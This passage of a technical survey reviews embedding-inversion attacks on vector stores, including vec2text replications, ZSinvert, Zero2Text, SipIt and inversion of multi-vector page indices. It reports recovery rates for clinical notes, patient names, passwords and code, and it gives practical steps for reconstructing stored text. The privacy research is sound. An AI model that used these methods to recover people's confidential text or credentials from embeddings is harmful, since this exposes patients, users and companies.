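The vec2text repository also includes an example of inverting embeddings that do not come from any single text. It mixes the GTR-base embeddings of the sentence about Jack Morris and the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities* in different proportions, then inverts each mixture with 20 rounds at beam width 4. With up to 20% of the second embedding mixed in, the method still returned the first sentence exactly. In an equal mix, it produced a text that begins with Morris's studies in New York and continues with epochs of wisdom and incredulity. This is only one example, but it suggests that if a store averages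 several embeddings into one, inverting the result could produce readable text that matches none of the originals.

### Repeating the 92% result

Two teams have tested the result for GTR-base, and both found about the same level of recovery. Seputis and colleagues ran the released weights on 1,000 passages with 50 rounds and beam search, and recovered 94.0% exactly, with a BLEU of 98.5. The original code came without scripts for most experiments, so they worked out many settings from its logs. Their repository for *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* has a configuration file for each experiment. Because they reused the original models, their run confirms the scoring but does not test whether another team could train such models.

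Zhuang and colleagues answered that by training their own. They also found two mistakes in the original experiment. First, 50.7% of the test passages also appeared in the training data. Second, Morris and colleagues had accidentally left out GTR-base's last layer, which transforms the averaged vector into the encoder's output, so they had inverted the averaged vectors instead.

The table shows exact match for the released models and for two retrained versions, before and after Zhuang and colleagues removed the overlapping passages. They used 50 rounds and a beam width of 8 throughout.

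| Models | All test passages | Overlap removed |
|---|---|---|
| Released by Morris and colleagues | 94.4% | 92.2% |
| Retrained, last layer still missing | 91.1% | 89.0% |
| Retrained, last layer restored | 94.0% | 90.1% |

Removing the overlap lowered the scores by two to four points. Zhuang and colleagues consider this drop negligible, and with samples of 1,000 passages, some of it could be due to chance. The models had evidently learned to invert the encoder rather than simply memorising their training passages. Restoring the last layer did not make inversion harder.

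The released inverter and corrector were trained on vectors taken before GTR-base's last layer, but a vector store that uses the model as its makers intended holds embeddings taken after it. An operator would have a strong reason to include the layer, because it raised the share of test questions whose answer appeared in the top ten search results from 63.4% to 71.8%. Anyone who wants to recover text from a real GTR-base store would therefore need to check which vectors it holds, and may need to retrain both models.

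Elaasar and Lopes also trained vec2text for GTR-base, and recovered only 9.0% of a set of short Wikipedia passages exactly. They warn against treating their figures as a replication. They allowed at most five greedy rounds and trained on web passages of up to 128 tokens, so their result mainly indicates how much worse the attack performs with less compute.

### The same search on other encoders

Zhuang and colleagues then trained vec2text against several encoders based on BERT, again with 32-token passages, 50 rounds and a beam width of 8. One was the Dense Passage Retriever (DPR), an encoder for finding passages that answer a question. They trained three versions of DPR that differed only in how the encoder combines its token vectors and how it measures similarity. BERT places a special marker in front of every text, and some encoders use that marker's vector as the embedding. Others average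 the vectors of all the tokens.

| Encoder | Source of the embedding | Token F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, not trained for search | Marker | 73 | 11.7% |
| BERT, not trained for search | Average | 94 | 51.6% |
| DPR, dot product | Marker | 91 | 43.0% |
| DPR, cosine similarity | Marker | 92 | 50.0% |
| DPR, cosine similarity | Average | 95 | 57.9% |
| SimLM, not trained for search | Marker | 97 | 64.4% |
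| GTR-base, last layer restored | Average, then last layer | 99 | 90.1% |

Averaging made the text easier to recover in both comparisons. A plausible reason is that every token contributes directly to an average, whereas the marker's vector contains only what the network's layers have passed on to it. The marker's vector can still carry a great deal of information, however. SimLM's initial training forced all the information about a passage through this one vector, and vec2text recovered more text from SimLM's vectors than from those of any version of DPR.

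Exact recovery from these encoders was far below the 92% reached with GTR-base. This may be because GTR-base, the inverter and the corrector all derive from T5 and so split text into the same tokens, though these experiments don't test that explanation. The 92% should therefore not be assumed for another encoder, even with the same passage length and search effort. Token F1 was still above 90 for all but one of these encoders, so most of the words were recovered even where the exact wording was not.

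An operator could not have predicted these differences from the encoders' search accuracy. The three versions of DPR returned an answer in the top ten results for 74.5% to 74.8% of questions, yet their exact-match rates spanned 15 points. GTR-base was slightly worse at search and by far the easiest to invert.

### The missing weights for ada-002

Seputis and colleagues recovered far less text from ada-002 embeddings than Morris and colleagues had reported. With 50 rounds and beam search on 32-token passages, they recovered 4.8% exactly instead of 60.9%, and BLEU was 43.4 instead of 83.4. This is almost certainly because they had to use models trained on longer passages. Morris and colleagues trained one set of models for ada-002 on passages of up to 32 tokens and another on passages of up to 128. They reported the 60.9% for the first set but released only the second.

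The released models work as described on texts closer to the length they were trained for. On passages averaging 81 tokens, Seputis and colleagues recovered 8.1% exactly, compared with 8.0% in the original paper. On the 32-token passages, extra greedy rounds lowered BLEU from 40.8 after one correction to 37.9 after 50. Seputis and colleagues have no firm explanation for why models trained on passages of up to 128 tokens do so badly on shorter ones.

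Their 4.8% therefore neither undermines nor confirms the 60.9%. It does indicate what a reader can expect from running the public weights on a store of short ada-002 records. These weights can recover some short texts intact, such as the repository's sentence about Jack Morris, but recovering them reliably would take a new inverter and corrector trained on texts of similar length.

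## How recovery changes with length, subject and kind of text

The highest recovery rates come from 32-token passages that resemble the inverter's training data. Many encoders accept texts of thousands of tokens, and operators commonly embed passages much longer than 32 tokens. A real store may also hold clinical notes, passwords, program code or scanned pages.

### Longer passages

Morris and colleagues trained their second set of ada-002 models on passages of up to 128 tokens and tested them on MS MARCO passages averaging 81 tokens, or about 60 words. The table compares the results with those for 32-token passages.

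| Search | 32 tokens: token F1 | 32 tokens: exact match | 81 tokens: token F1 | 81 tokens: exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverter only | 61 | 0% | 54 | 0.6% |
| 50 corrections | 87 | 14.8% | 78 | 3.4% |
| 50 corrections, beam width 8 | 96 | 60.9% | 84 | 8.0% |

With the strongest search, exact match fell from 60.9% on shorter texts to 8.0% on longer ones, while token F1 fell only from 96 to 84. Seputis and colleagues repeated the test on the longer texts and got an exact match of 8.1% and a token F1 of 84.

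Exact match would fall with length even if the method were equally accurate on every token, because a longer passage has more tokens to get wrong. A method that gets each token right 98.5% of the time, independently of the others, recovers about 62% of 32-token passages but 29% of 81-token ones. The measured 8% is well below that, so accuracy per token must also have dropped.

The errors are also spread unevenly across passages. If every token in the longer passages had the same 16% chance of being wrong, fewer than one passage in a million would be recovered perfectly. Some passages must therefore be recovered whole while others are much worse than average. The perfect ones are probably shorter than most, since 81 tokens is only the mean length.

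### Sixteen tokens to 128

Morris and colleagues also tested vec2text on BEIR, a collection of datasets for evaluating search engines. Seputis and colleagues worked out from the original logs that these tests used the 128-token ada-002 models, with 50 rounds and a beam width of 8. They repeated nine of the tests on 200 texts each.

| Dataset | Kind of text | Mean tokens | BLEU, original | BLEU, repeated | Token F1, original | Token F1, repeated |
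|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quora | Questions from users | 15.7 | 95.5 | 95.1 | 98.6 | 98.5 |
| Signal1M | Tweets | 23.7 | 80.7 | 57.7 | 92.5 | 80.1 |
| MS MARCO | Web passages | 72.1 | 59.6 | 58.1 | 86.1 | 84.9 |
| Climate-FEVER | Wikipedia | 73.4 | 44.9 | 54.8 | 82.6 | 80.5 |
| Natural Questions | Wikipedia | 94.7 | 32.7 | 14.7 | 72.7 | 53.0 |
| Robust04 | News | 127.3 | 15.5 | 14.8 | 54.5 | 43.9 |
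| BioASQ | Biomedical abstracts | 127.4 | 22.8 | 8.6 | 59.5 | 42.7 |
| SciFact | Scientific abstracts | 127.4 | 16.6 | 9.1 | 56.6 | 43.8 |
| TREC-News | News | 128.0 | 14.5 | 7.9 | 51.5 | 36.4 |

Morris and colleagues recovered 66% of the Quora questions exactly. Their output for TREC-News contained about half the right tokens but few of the original phrases.

The repeated scores are lower on most datasets, and on Natural Questions and BioASQ they are less than half the original ones. Seputis and colleagues think the difference may be partly due to the unreleased model versions and the small original samples, which had as few as 90 texts for some datasets. The repeated scores are the better guide for anyone planning to use the public weights.

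Length explains only part of the decline, because the kind of text also changes. The short datasets contain everyday questions and tweets, while the long ones contain abstracts and news articles. In the original results, MS MARCO scored 15 BLEU points above Climate-FEVER at almost the same length, probably because the models had trained on MS MARCO passages. Among the original datasets averaging 125 tokens or more, BLEU scores ranged from 14.5 for TREC-News to 25.8 for NFCorpus, a set of medical documents.

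The researchers probably cut most of these documents off at 128 tokens, since the averages in the last four rows are close to 128. The scores therefore apply to the openings of articles and abstracts, and don't show what an inverter could recover from the embedding of a whole article.

### Matching the inverter to the chunk size

To separate the effect of length from that of subject, Seputis and colleagues ran both released inverters on MS MARCO texts of different lengths. Each worked best near its training length, which was 32 tokens for the GTR-base inverter and 128 for the ada-002 inverter. So longer texts are not always harder for a given inverter, even though the best achievable result gets worse with length.

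The released ada-002 models did badly on passages cut to 32 tokens, yet they scored a BLEU of 95 on Quora questions half as long, so shortness itself can't be the reason. The cause may be that the cut passages usually stop mid-sentence, while the Quora questions are complete. In training, the models would have seen such abrupt endings mainly at 128 tokens. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation.

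An inverter trained on texts of one length can add content when it reconstructs a shorter text. *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Xiao, 2026) describes a newer model that starts with 32 masked tokens and fills them in over several steps. All its training texts were 32 tokens long. Given the embedding of "The advancement of artificial intelligence has fundamentally transformed modern society", it wrote that "the revolution of artificial society" is a new technology, then added a second sentence about the goal of the world. The original has ten words and the output has about thirty, because the model was trained to fill all 32 tokens.

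Anyone reconstructing text from a vector store should therefore find out its chunk size, perhaps from the indexing software's settings, and train the reconstruction model on texts of that length. If the chunks vary in length, the training texts should too.

### How much an embedding could hold

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, give a simple bound on the number of tokens L that a vector can determine:

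L ≤ (d × b) / log₂|V|

Here d is the number of values in the vector, b is the number of bits per value and |V| is the vocabulary size. For GTR-base, dividing the vector's 24,576 bits by about 15 bits per token gives 1,638 tokens.

| Length of text | Bits needed at 15 per token | Share of a GTR-base embedding |
|---|---|---|
| 32 tokens | 480 | 2% |
| 81 tokens | 1,215 | 5% |
| 128 tokens | 1,920 | 8% |
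| 1,638 tokens | 24,570 | 100% |
| 8,000 tokens | 120,000 | 488% |

No method could recover every possible 8,000-token text from one such embedding, because there are far more texts of that length than distinct embeddings. Real text is more predictable than this count assumes. But even if a good language model could narrow each token down to 16 equally likely options, each token would need 4 bits and the whole text 32,000 bits, which is still more than the embedding can hold.

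The bound doesn't guarantee that text shorter than 1,638 tokens can be recovered. It assumes that every bit can carry information about the wording, but training an encoder for search doesn't require it to preserve every word. The last few bits of each number may also be mostly rounding error from the encoder's arithmetic.

Kuratov and colleagues measured how much text a vector can hold in practice when no encoder is involved. They placed a single vector at the front of a fixed language model's input and, for each text, adjusted the vector by gradient descent until the model predicted the text's tokens from it. They counted a length as recoverable if the model got more than 99% of the tokens right when given the correct earlier tokens at each step.

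Llama-3.1-8B reconstructed 1,568 tokens from one vector. Llama-3.2-1B reconstructed 512, about a quarter of the 1,931 that the formula allows for a vector of its size at 16 bits per value. Other models with about a billion parameters reconstructed between 128 and 512. The usable capacity of a vector therefore depends heavily on the model that decodes it.

The amount of text that can be recovered from a vector depends on how predictable the text is. For Llama-3.1-8B, the limit was 1,568 tokens for prose and 792 for random words. The vector removed about the same total uncertainty in both cases, but random words used up its capacity faster because the language model could predict less of the text without the vector.

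The researchers fitted each of these vectors to a known text, whereas an encoder produces an embedding in a single pass and for a different purpose. The vectors are therefore not embeddings, and the experiment shows only that a vector of ordinary size can hold hundreds of tokens.

An ada-002 embedding has 49,152 bits at 32 bits per number, about 40 times what an 81-token passage needs, so vec2text's failures on passages of that length aren't due to a lack of space. Either the encoder didn't preserve the wording clearly enough or vec2text's search failed to find it. The search is at least partly responsible, since keeping several guesses raised exact match from 3.4% to 8.0% on the same embeddings.

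The encoder probably contributes too. After 50 greedy rounds, the reconstructions of these passages had a mean cosine similarity of 0.99 to the target but an average token F1 of only 78, so many wrong words had barely changed the embedding. In an encoder that averages its token vectors, each token accounts for 1/32 of the average in a 32-token text but only 1/81 in an 81-token text. A single wrong word therefore changes the embedding less in a longer passage, which gives the corrector a smaller difference to use.

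### Chunks of several hundred tokens

Little work has been published on inverting single embeddings of chunks this long. Morris and colleagues tested texts of up to 128 tokens, and in The Gradient, Morris left the relationship between text length, embedding size and recovery for later research. Xiao's 2026 experiments covered three recent encoders but used 32-token texts.

Some related research uses longer texts, but it works with the internal states of language models. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025) describes an inverter trained on a dataset with prompts of up to 3,384 tokens. The researchers got their best results when they limited the training texts to 256 tokens, or 512 for models with 70 billion parameters, and a limit of 1,024 could make the output worse. This kind of attack has much more information than a stored embedding provides, because a language model produces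 an internal state for every token. *Rep2Text* (2025) is closer to the vector-store problem because it studies how much of a text can be recovered from the last token's state alone, though that state still comes from a model trained to predict the next token rather than an encoder trained for search.

Judging by the results at 128 tokens, someone who inverts the embedding of a 400-token chunk with current methods would probably learn its subject and some of its vocabulary. They would be unlikely to recover its exact wording, even though the chunk needs at most 6,000 bits and a GTR-base embedding can hold four times that.

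### Clinical notes

Morris and colleagues kept the length and encoder fixed and changed the subject to clinical notes. They used a version of MIMIC-III, a research database of hospital notes, in which other researchers had inserted fake names where the publishers had removed the patients' names. They cut each note to 32 tokens, kept only notes with at least one name, and embedded them with GTR-base. The reconstruction models had been trained on Wikipedia.

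| Method | First names | Last names | Full names | Token F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverter only | 40.0% | 27.8% | 10.8% | 33 | 0% |
| With corrections | 94.2% | 95.3% | 89.2% | 81 | 26.0% |

With the same encoder, exact recovery was 92% on Wikipedia passages of the same length, so the drop to 26.0% on clinical notes is largely due to their shorthand. The reconstruction of one note changed "infant remains orally intubated" to "infant remains intubated orally" and scrambled the abbreviations around it.

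Recovery was far better for names (89.2%) than for whole notes (26.0%). The figure for names matters more to a privacy officer, because a full name and a rough idea of the treatment can be enough to identify a patient and reveal the illness. But recovered names aren't always right. In the same note, the surname Arntson came back as Arpson, which looks just as plausible to someone who doesn't know the patient.

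General medical words such as "arrived" and "transferred" were the easiest clinical terms to recover. Specific words such as "hypoxic", and details such as when ventilation stopped, were the hardest. This fits Morris and colleagues' finding on scientific papers that models recovered words more reliably when they were common in the training data. The models still recovered some words that had never occurred in training, probably by assembling them from familiar tokens.

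It is hard to tell whether specialist text is recovered less accurately because the encoder represents it poorly or because the inverter was trained on too little of it. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *Zero2Text*, with a method that trains no inverter. A general language model proposes words, and the method keeps those that bring the text's embedding closer to the target. They tested it on 200 web passages from MS MARCO and 200 biomedical texts from PubMed, under four encoders. ROUGE-1, a measure of how many of the original words reappear, was only one to five points lower on the biomedical texts. Under text-embedding-3-small, it was 37.9 for the web passages and 36.4 for the biomedical texts.

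This suggests that much of the loss on specialist subjects comes from the inverter's training data. If so, training on similar texts should help. The evidence is limited because the method recovers too little text in either field to show how well the encoders preserve exact wording.

### Passwords

Passwords are short, but they often lack grammar or meaning from which to guess a missing part. Seputis and colleagues embedded 3,000 passwords from a 2015 leak at the web host 000Webhost, 1,000 at each of three strength levels. They used the released vec2text models without further training.

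| Strength | Example | Mean tokens | Exact match, ada-002 | Exact match, GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | sandy13 | 3.5 | 36% | 0% |
| Medium | huevos1998 | 4.6 | 22% | 0% |
| Hard | 5V7bWkzQxNAPVBzI | 11.2 | 4% | 0% |

An 11-token password takes about 165 bits to store, a tiny fraction of the size of either embedding, so embedding size does not explain the failures on hard passwords. These passwords contain little that a language model could predict, so the inverter has to get every character, including its case, from the embedding.

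With ada-002, token F1 on the easy passwords was 36, the same as the exact-match rate, so failed attempts had almost no tokens in common with the password. The GTR-base models had a similar F1 of 37 on these passwords but never recovered a whole one. Seputis and colleagues suggest that the smaller training set may be the reason. Another reason could be that these models were trained only on passages cut to 32 tokens.

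The researchers embedded each password alone. An agent's memory is more likely to hold a sentence such as "the password for the test server is huevos1998", and the experiment didn't measure how often the password could be recovered from such a sentence. The surrounding words would make the text more like the training data, but the password would also account for a smaller part of the embedding.

### Instructions, encyclopaedia text and code

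Elaasar and Lopes compared five kinds of text at a nearly constant length of 60 to 80 characters, or about a dozen words. They collected 800 texts of each kind and attacked three encoders. The table gives exact-match rates, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

| Kind of text | GTR-base | mistral-embed | text-embedding-3-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8% | 31.6% | 47.4% |
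| General instructions | 11.1% | 18.5% | 24.5% |
| Paraphrased instructions | 8.1% | 12.6% | 19.8% |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0% | 9.9% | 14.4% |
| Short code snippets | 6.0% | 7.0% | 9.8% |

The health-related texts are prompts that people might type into a chatbot, selected by keywords such as "symptom" and "vaccine", and are very different from the hospital notes in MIMIC-III. Many follow stock patterns such as "What are the symptoms of…". Elaasar and Lopes think this repetition may explain the high scores, although they did not test it. A formulaic opening makes most of the sentence easy to guess, but an exact match still requires recovering the name of the disease.

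Wording seems to affect recovery even when the meaning stays the same. When Elaasar and Lopes had a language model paraphrase each general instruction, exact match fell by three to six points for every encoder. The paraphrases were probably less conventional, and so harder for the inverter to guess.

Code had the lowest exact-match rate under every encoder. The snippets were one or two lines of Python, JavaScript or SQL. Even these low rates may overstate recovery, because the scoring ignored capitalization and changing a capital letter can break a program. Punctuation is a likely cause of the errors. Code is full of characters like brackets and dashes, which Morris and colleagues found their models often got wrong in ordinary prose, despite having seen them many times in training.

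These results are somewhat reassuring for companies such as Cursor that store embeddings of customers' code, since whole files should be harder to recover than single lines. But Elaasar and Lopes tested only inverters trained on web passages, and an attacker interested in code would train one on code.

None of these figures is comparable to the 92% that Morris and colleagues reported for GTR-base, because the two experiments differ in almost every respect that affects recovery.

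| Setting | Morris and colleagues, GTR-base | Elaasar and Lopes |
|---|---|---|
| Training texts | Wikipedia, cut to 32 tokens | Web passages, up to 128 tokens |
| Test texts | Same source and length as in training | Other sources, about a dozen words |
| Passes through the training data | 100 | 2 |
| Corrections | 50 | At most 5 |
| Guesses kept per round | 8 | 1 |

The original GTR-base results show that the search settings alone make a large difference. The Quora result also suggests that recovery of short instructions could be much higher than 24.5%. The Quora questions are about as long and also came from outside the training data, yet the full search recovered 66% of them from ada-002 embeddings.

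The order of the encoders is also uncertain. The inverter that Elaasar and Lopes chose for text-embedding-3-small was trained for 136,772 steps, four times as many as the one for GTR-base, and each result comes from a single training run. The health and code results differ so widely that the broad pattern probably holds under this attack, but the gap between two encoders could change considerably with more training or a longer search.

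All of these texts are in English. Xiao's multilingual examples suggest that recovery can be much worse in other languages. The model turned the embedding of a Spanish sentence about artificial intelligence changing society into English text about a "modern revolution of the artificial society" in the United States. It also turned German, French, Japanese and Chinese versions into loose English, even though its training data was multilingual. These are a handful of examples from one small inverter, so they are weak evidence of what the embeddings contain.

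### Several vectors for one page

Some search systems store many vectors per document, which removes the limit that a single embedding imposes. In visual document search, a model divides an image of the page into small squares, called patches, and computes one vector for each. Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026) attacked one such system, Tomoro-ColQwen3-8B, in *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices*. It stores an average of 1,241 vectors per page, each with 320 numbers, for a total of about 397,000 numbers. A GTR-base embedding has 768.

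The system scores a page d against a query q by finding the best-matching page vector for each query vector and adding up the results:

S(q, d) = Σᵢ maxⱼ (qᵢ · dⱼ)

Liu and colleagues' inverter produces an image of the page, and text-recognition software then extracts the text. They trained the inverter on 682,818 public pages and their vectors. The inverter turns random noise into a page image in 50 steps, using each stored vector to guide what appears at the corresponding position.

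The attacker needs only the stored vectors and a set of public encoders. To identify the encoder, Liu and colleagues compared the vectors with those that each of 13 candidates produced for 2,000 reference pages. They picked the right one in all 26,000 trials. Vertically adjacent patches tend to have similar vectors, so the similarities repeat at intervals of one row. Liu and colleagues used this interval to find the width of a page in patches, and got the right page shape 99.2% of the time.

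The attack was tested on 2,000 pages from professional documents, none of them from the training collections. Reconstructions were then used as queries to test whether each was specific to its page, meaning that the original ranked first among 19,252 stored pages.

| Stored vectors | Words recovered | Numbers, capitalized words and acronyms recovered | Original page ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
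| In original order | 47.4% | 45.0% | 98.4% |
| Merged, a third as many | 7.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% |
| Merged, a ninth as many | 8.1% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Shuffled | 8.4% | 4.8% | 3.8% |
| Shuffled, then put back in order | 23.1% | 21.2% | 93.5% |
| Comparison: nearest training page | 23.4% | 14.6% | 19.9% |

The last row is a baseline that returns the most similar page from the training data. It matches 23.4% of the words because documents of the same kind share much of their vocabulary. The inverter scored twice as high overall and three times as high on numbers, capitalized words and acronyms. In an excerpt from a statistical table that the researchers chose as an illustration, it reproduced 59 of 60 numbers.

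Merging similar vectors, known as pooling, is a common way to save space. It reduced recovery to below the level of the nearest training page, while search quality stayed at 99.2% of its original level with a third as many vectors and 97.8% with a ninth. But Liu and colleagues did not try to work out where on the page the merged vectors belonged, so a better attack may still succeed.

Shuffling the vectors doesn't affect search, because the scoring formula gives the same result in any order. But it protects the pages less than it first seemed to, when it appeared to work about as well as pooling. The encoder computes each vector in the context of the whole page, so the vector still contains traces of its patch's position. Liu and colleagues trained a second model to predict each vector's row and column, then assigned every vector to a separate place on the grid. The predictions were off by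 an average of 1.8 rows and 4.5 columns, compared with 12.6 and 11.3 for a random arrangement.

The reconstructions were accurate enough to link 93.5% of them to the right page, but they were less useful for reading the page. They recovered no more of its words than the nearest training page did, and many lines appeared at the wrong height. The inverter did recover more of the page's numbers, capitalized words and acronyms than the nearest training page contained, so it captured some details specific to the page.

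The same approach worked much less well on a second system, ColQwen3.5-4.5B. The inverter recovered 7.9% of the words, compared with 22.3% from the nearest training page, although 70.2% of its reconstructions could still be matched to the right original. Training on about half as many pages does not explain the gap, because the first system's inverter recovered 55.5% of the words, more than before, when Liu and colleagues retrained it on the same smaller collections. The difference must come from the encoders, which divide the page into different numbers of patches and process it at different resolutions. The researchers could not tell which property was responsible.

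## Choosing a method by what the reader can access

Vec2text needs black-box access to the encoder, millions of training pairs and several days of computing before it can reconstruct any text. Readers with less access have to use a different method, while those with more may not need to invert the embeddings at all.

### Looking up known texts

The operator of an AI agent often keeps logs of its prompts, messages and tool outputs, and the text behind a stored embedding may already be in them. The reader can find it by running each logged text through the same encoder and looking for a stored embedding with a cosine similarity of 1. The vector store can do this comparison, as it does for any query. Embedding a million logged texts of 70 tokens each would cost about $7 at OpenAI's 2023 price.

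The match has to be almost perfect. In the Nabo Gass example, a guess with the wrong birthday and the wrong town still scored 0.99, so a score that high shows only that the log contains something similar. The reader also has to prepare the text as the operator's software did, including where it split the text into chunks and any label it put in front. Some encoders need "passage:" before a stored text and "query:" before a question. If the agent summarised a conversation before storing it, no log entry will match exactly, though the nearest one may still reveal the subject.

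If a record follows a known pattern and has a limited set of possible values, the reader can generate candidates without a log. Suppose an agent records bookings in the form "Dana told the agent to book two … for …". Forty plausible nouns and seven days of the week make 280 sentences, which take very little compute to embed, and the right one should score 1. If none does, the true value isn't on the list.

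Lookup can work with the wrong encoder if it is closely related to the right one. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared embeddings of the same texts from different public encoders, in batches of 8,192. Three of the encoders, GTE, E5 and Stella, were built on BERT. An embedding from one of these three was closest to another's embedding of the same text at least 99% of the time, without any conversion. The rate was zero between encoders built on different networks.

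### Using the encoder's weights

A stored embedding can be hard to read even with the encoder's weights. Song and Raghunathan used gradient search and recovered almost none of the words from BERT embeddings. The weights still help because the reader can run the encoder locally as often as necessary, without paying for each query or sending near-copies of confidential records to a provider.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves a result about decoder-only language models, which read text from left to right and compute a vector called a hidden state at each token. Two different prompts produce different hidden states at the last token, with probability one over the random weights from which training starts.

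Nikolaou and colleagues treat the distance between two prompts' hidden states as a function of the model's weights. This function is smooth enough that it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. They rule out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different hidden states. Randomly chosen weights then have zero probability of being in the zero-volume set, and gradient descent can't move them into it. The researchers also compared the last hidden states of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, in several models and found no two the same.

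Their recovery algorithm, SipIt, needs the hidden states of all the tokens. In a left-to-right model, the state at position t depends only on the tokens up to t. SipIt therefore works as follows:

1. It tries possible first tokens until one produces the first recorded state.
2. It keeps that token and tries possible second tokens until one produces the second state.
3. It continues in this way to the end of the prompt.

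For T tokens and a vocabulary of size |V|, this takes at most T × |V| trials. For a 32-token prompt and a vocabulary of 32,000, the limit is about a million trials, a tiny fraction of the possible strings. SipIt uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first. On a compressed version of Mistral-7B, it tried about 60 tokens per position on average. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens exactly, in an average of 28 seconds each.

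SipIt doesn't work on an ordinary vector store, which holds one vector for the whole text. To check the first word of the sentence about Dana, SipIt needs a state that depends on that word alone, but an averaged embedding mixes the contributions of all the words. Many encoders, including BERT and GTR-base, also process text in both directions, so even if a store kept their vector for every token, the first vector would depend on later words that the reader hadn't yet recovered.

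The proof covers the last hidden state by itself, so an encoder that uses the last state of a decoder-only model nearly meets its conditions. But the proof doesn't show how to find the one text that fits a vector. Nikolaou and colleagues say recovery from a single final vector is possible in principle and leave an efficient method to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), a study of gradient-based search, also assumes one vector per token. The proof also treats states as exact real numbers, but a stored embedding has a limited number of bits, so some very long texts must share the same embedding.

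### Querying the encoder without training an inverter

If the reader can query the encoder but doesn't want to train an inverter for it, a general language model can propose texts. ZSinvert, which Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov introduced in 2025, works in three stages:

1. A language model begins writing from an open-ended prompt. At each step, it proposes several next tokens, and the software embeds the partial texts and keeps those closest to the target embedding. The result is a rough text on roughly the right subject.
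2. The model paraphrases this text under the same guidance. Several rounds of paraphrasing bring the wording closer to the original.
3. A correction model, trained offline beforehand, revises the result. It isn't specific to any encoder, so one correction model serves them all.

The first stage is a beam search like the one in GPT-2-style inverters, except that it ranks partial sentences by how close their embeddings are to the target embedding. This ranking is imperfect because the target embedding represents the whole text, so a correct opening may score lower than a vague sentence that covers the full subject. This is one reason to follow the search with paraphrasing.

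ZSinvert reaches a token F1 of about 50 to 60. The early one-pass methods had similar scores on 32-token passages, while vec2text with its full search reached 99 for GTR-base. ZSinvert needs about 90 seconds per embedding on one graphics card, so a million records would take about 25,000 hours. Vec2text needs about 14 seconds per embedding at its strongest setting, but it must be trained first. Given the training times Elaasar and Lopes reported, vec2text takes less total time than ZSinvert above roughly ten thousand records. The cards and settings differed, so this threshold is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

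Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov also used ZSinvert to invert embeddings of internal Enron emails. A language model classified more than 80% of the reconstructions as leaking information about the original. The classification was only yes or no, so a single correct name or topic could be enough for a yes. The figure is therefore a measure of how often ZSinvert gives some idea of what an email was about, but a poor measure of how much of the email it recovers.

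ZSinvert queries the target encoder for every partial sentence it considers. Zero2Text (Kim and colleagues) needs fewer queries because it predicts most of the embeddings instead. It uses a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, to propose words and a freely available encoder on the reader's own machine to embed the candidates. It then estimates the embeddings the target encoder would give them.

The estimate comes from a matrix W, which converts local embeddings into the target encoder's space. Let the rows of L be the local embeddings of all the texts sent to the target encoder so far, and the rows of E the embeddings that came back. Zero2Text computes

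W = (LᵀL + λI)⁻¹ LᵀE

This is ridge regression, which finds the matrix W that best maps L to E while the λ term keeps W's entries small. Without that term, the problem would have no unique solution at first, because the reader has only a few texts from which to fit W's hundreds of thousands of entries.

For each new word, Zero2Text goes through these steps:

1. The language model proposes a varied set of next words.
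2. The local encoder embeds the resulting partial sentences, and W converts the embeddings.
3. The software ranks the sentences by a score that combines the language model's preference with the similarity to the stored embedding.
4. It sends the best few to the target encoder and recalculates W from the answers.
5. It ranks all the sentences again with the new W and keeps the best ones for the next word.

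The score for a candidate is

S = Z(y) + c × Z(cos(ẽ, e))

Here y is the language model's raw score for the word, ẽ is the converted embedding and e is the stored one. Z puts the two quantities on the same scale. The weight c is the average similarity between the converted embeddings and those the target encoder returned, so the search relies more on W as its predictions improve. Because W becomes more accurate with every embedding the encoder returns, Zero2Text sends fewer candidates at each new word.

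On web passages from MS MARCO, Zero2Text's ROUGE-L was between 19 and 26 out of 100, depending on the encoder. The average cosine similarity between the embeddings of its reconstructions and the target embeddings was 0.66 to 0.75. Even vec2text's guesses with a similarity of 0.99 contained many wrong words, so Zero2Text's output is usually a loose account of the subject. Zero2Text also can't reproduce accented names or text in other scripts, because it allows only tokens made of basic Latin characters.

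Zhuang and colleagues found that GTR-base was the easiest of the encoders they tested for vec2text to invert. Zero2Text, however, had its lowest score on GTR-base and its highest ROUGE-L on OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. An encoder's exposure therefore depends partly on the inversion method, and a low score under one method is weak evidence that the encoder is safe.

### Training now and reading later

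Vec2text, ZSinvert and Zero2Text query the encoder for every record they reconstruct. A provider may withdraw an encoder while its embeddings remain in vector stores. Someone who had access to the encoder earlier can still reconstruct text from those embeddings with an inverter that works without re-embedding, such as GEIA or the diffusion model that Xiao published in 2026.

A text diffusion model learns to restore words that the training software has hidden behind mask tokens. Xiao's model receives the embedding as an additional input at every layer. Small networks convert the embedding into two sets of numbers, γ and β, which scale and shift the layer's internal values h:

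h′ = γ × (h − μ)/σ + β

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of h. To reconstruct a record's text, the model predicts all the masked tokens together and fills them in over eight passes. Unlike a GPT-2-style inverter, it can mask uncertain tokens again and predict them again. Re-masking the least certain 5% after each pass raised the share of correctly placed tokens from 65.2% to 67.8%.

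Xiao describes the method as needing no access to the encoder, but this is true only after training. Xiao trained a separate model for each encoder on the embeddings of two million texts. A reader who has never been able to query the encoder would need a similar number of texts paired with their embeddings from another source.

In a blog post, Xiao lists 81.3% accuracy for the encoder Qwen3-Embedding without labeling it a training figure. The revised paper gives a range of 76% to 81% across three encoders and states that these are training figures, which don't show how well the model handles new texts. When Xiao inverted embeddings of one sentence in ten languages, average similarity to the target was only 0.59 to 0.72 with the best setting for each encoder. The highest exact-match rate in the paper is 13.1%, and the paper doesn't make clear whether those texts were new to the model.

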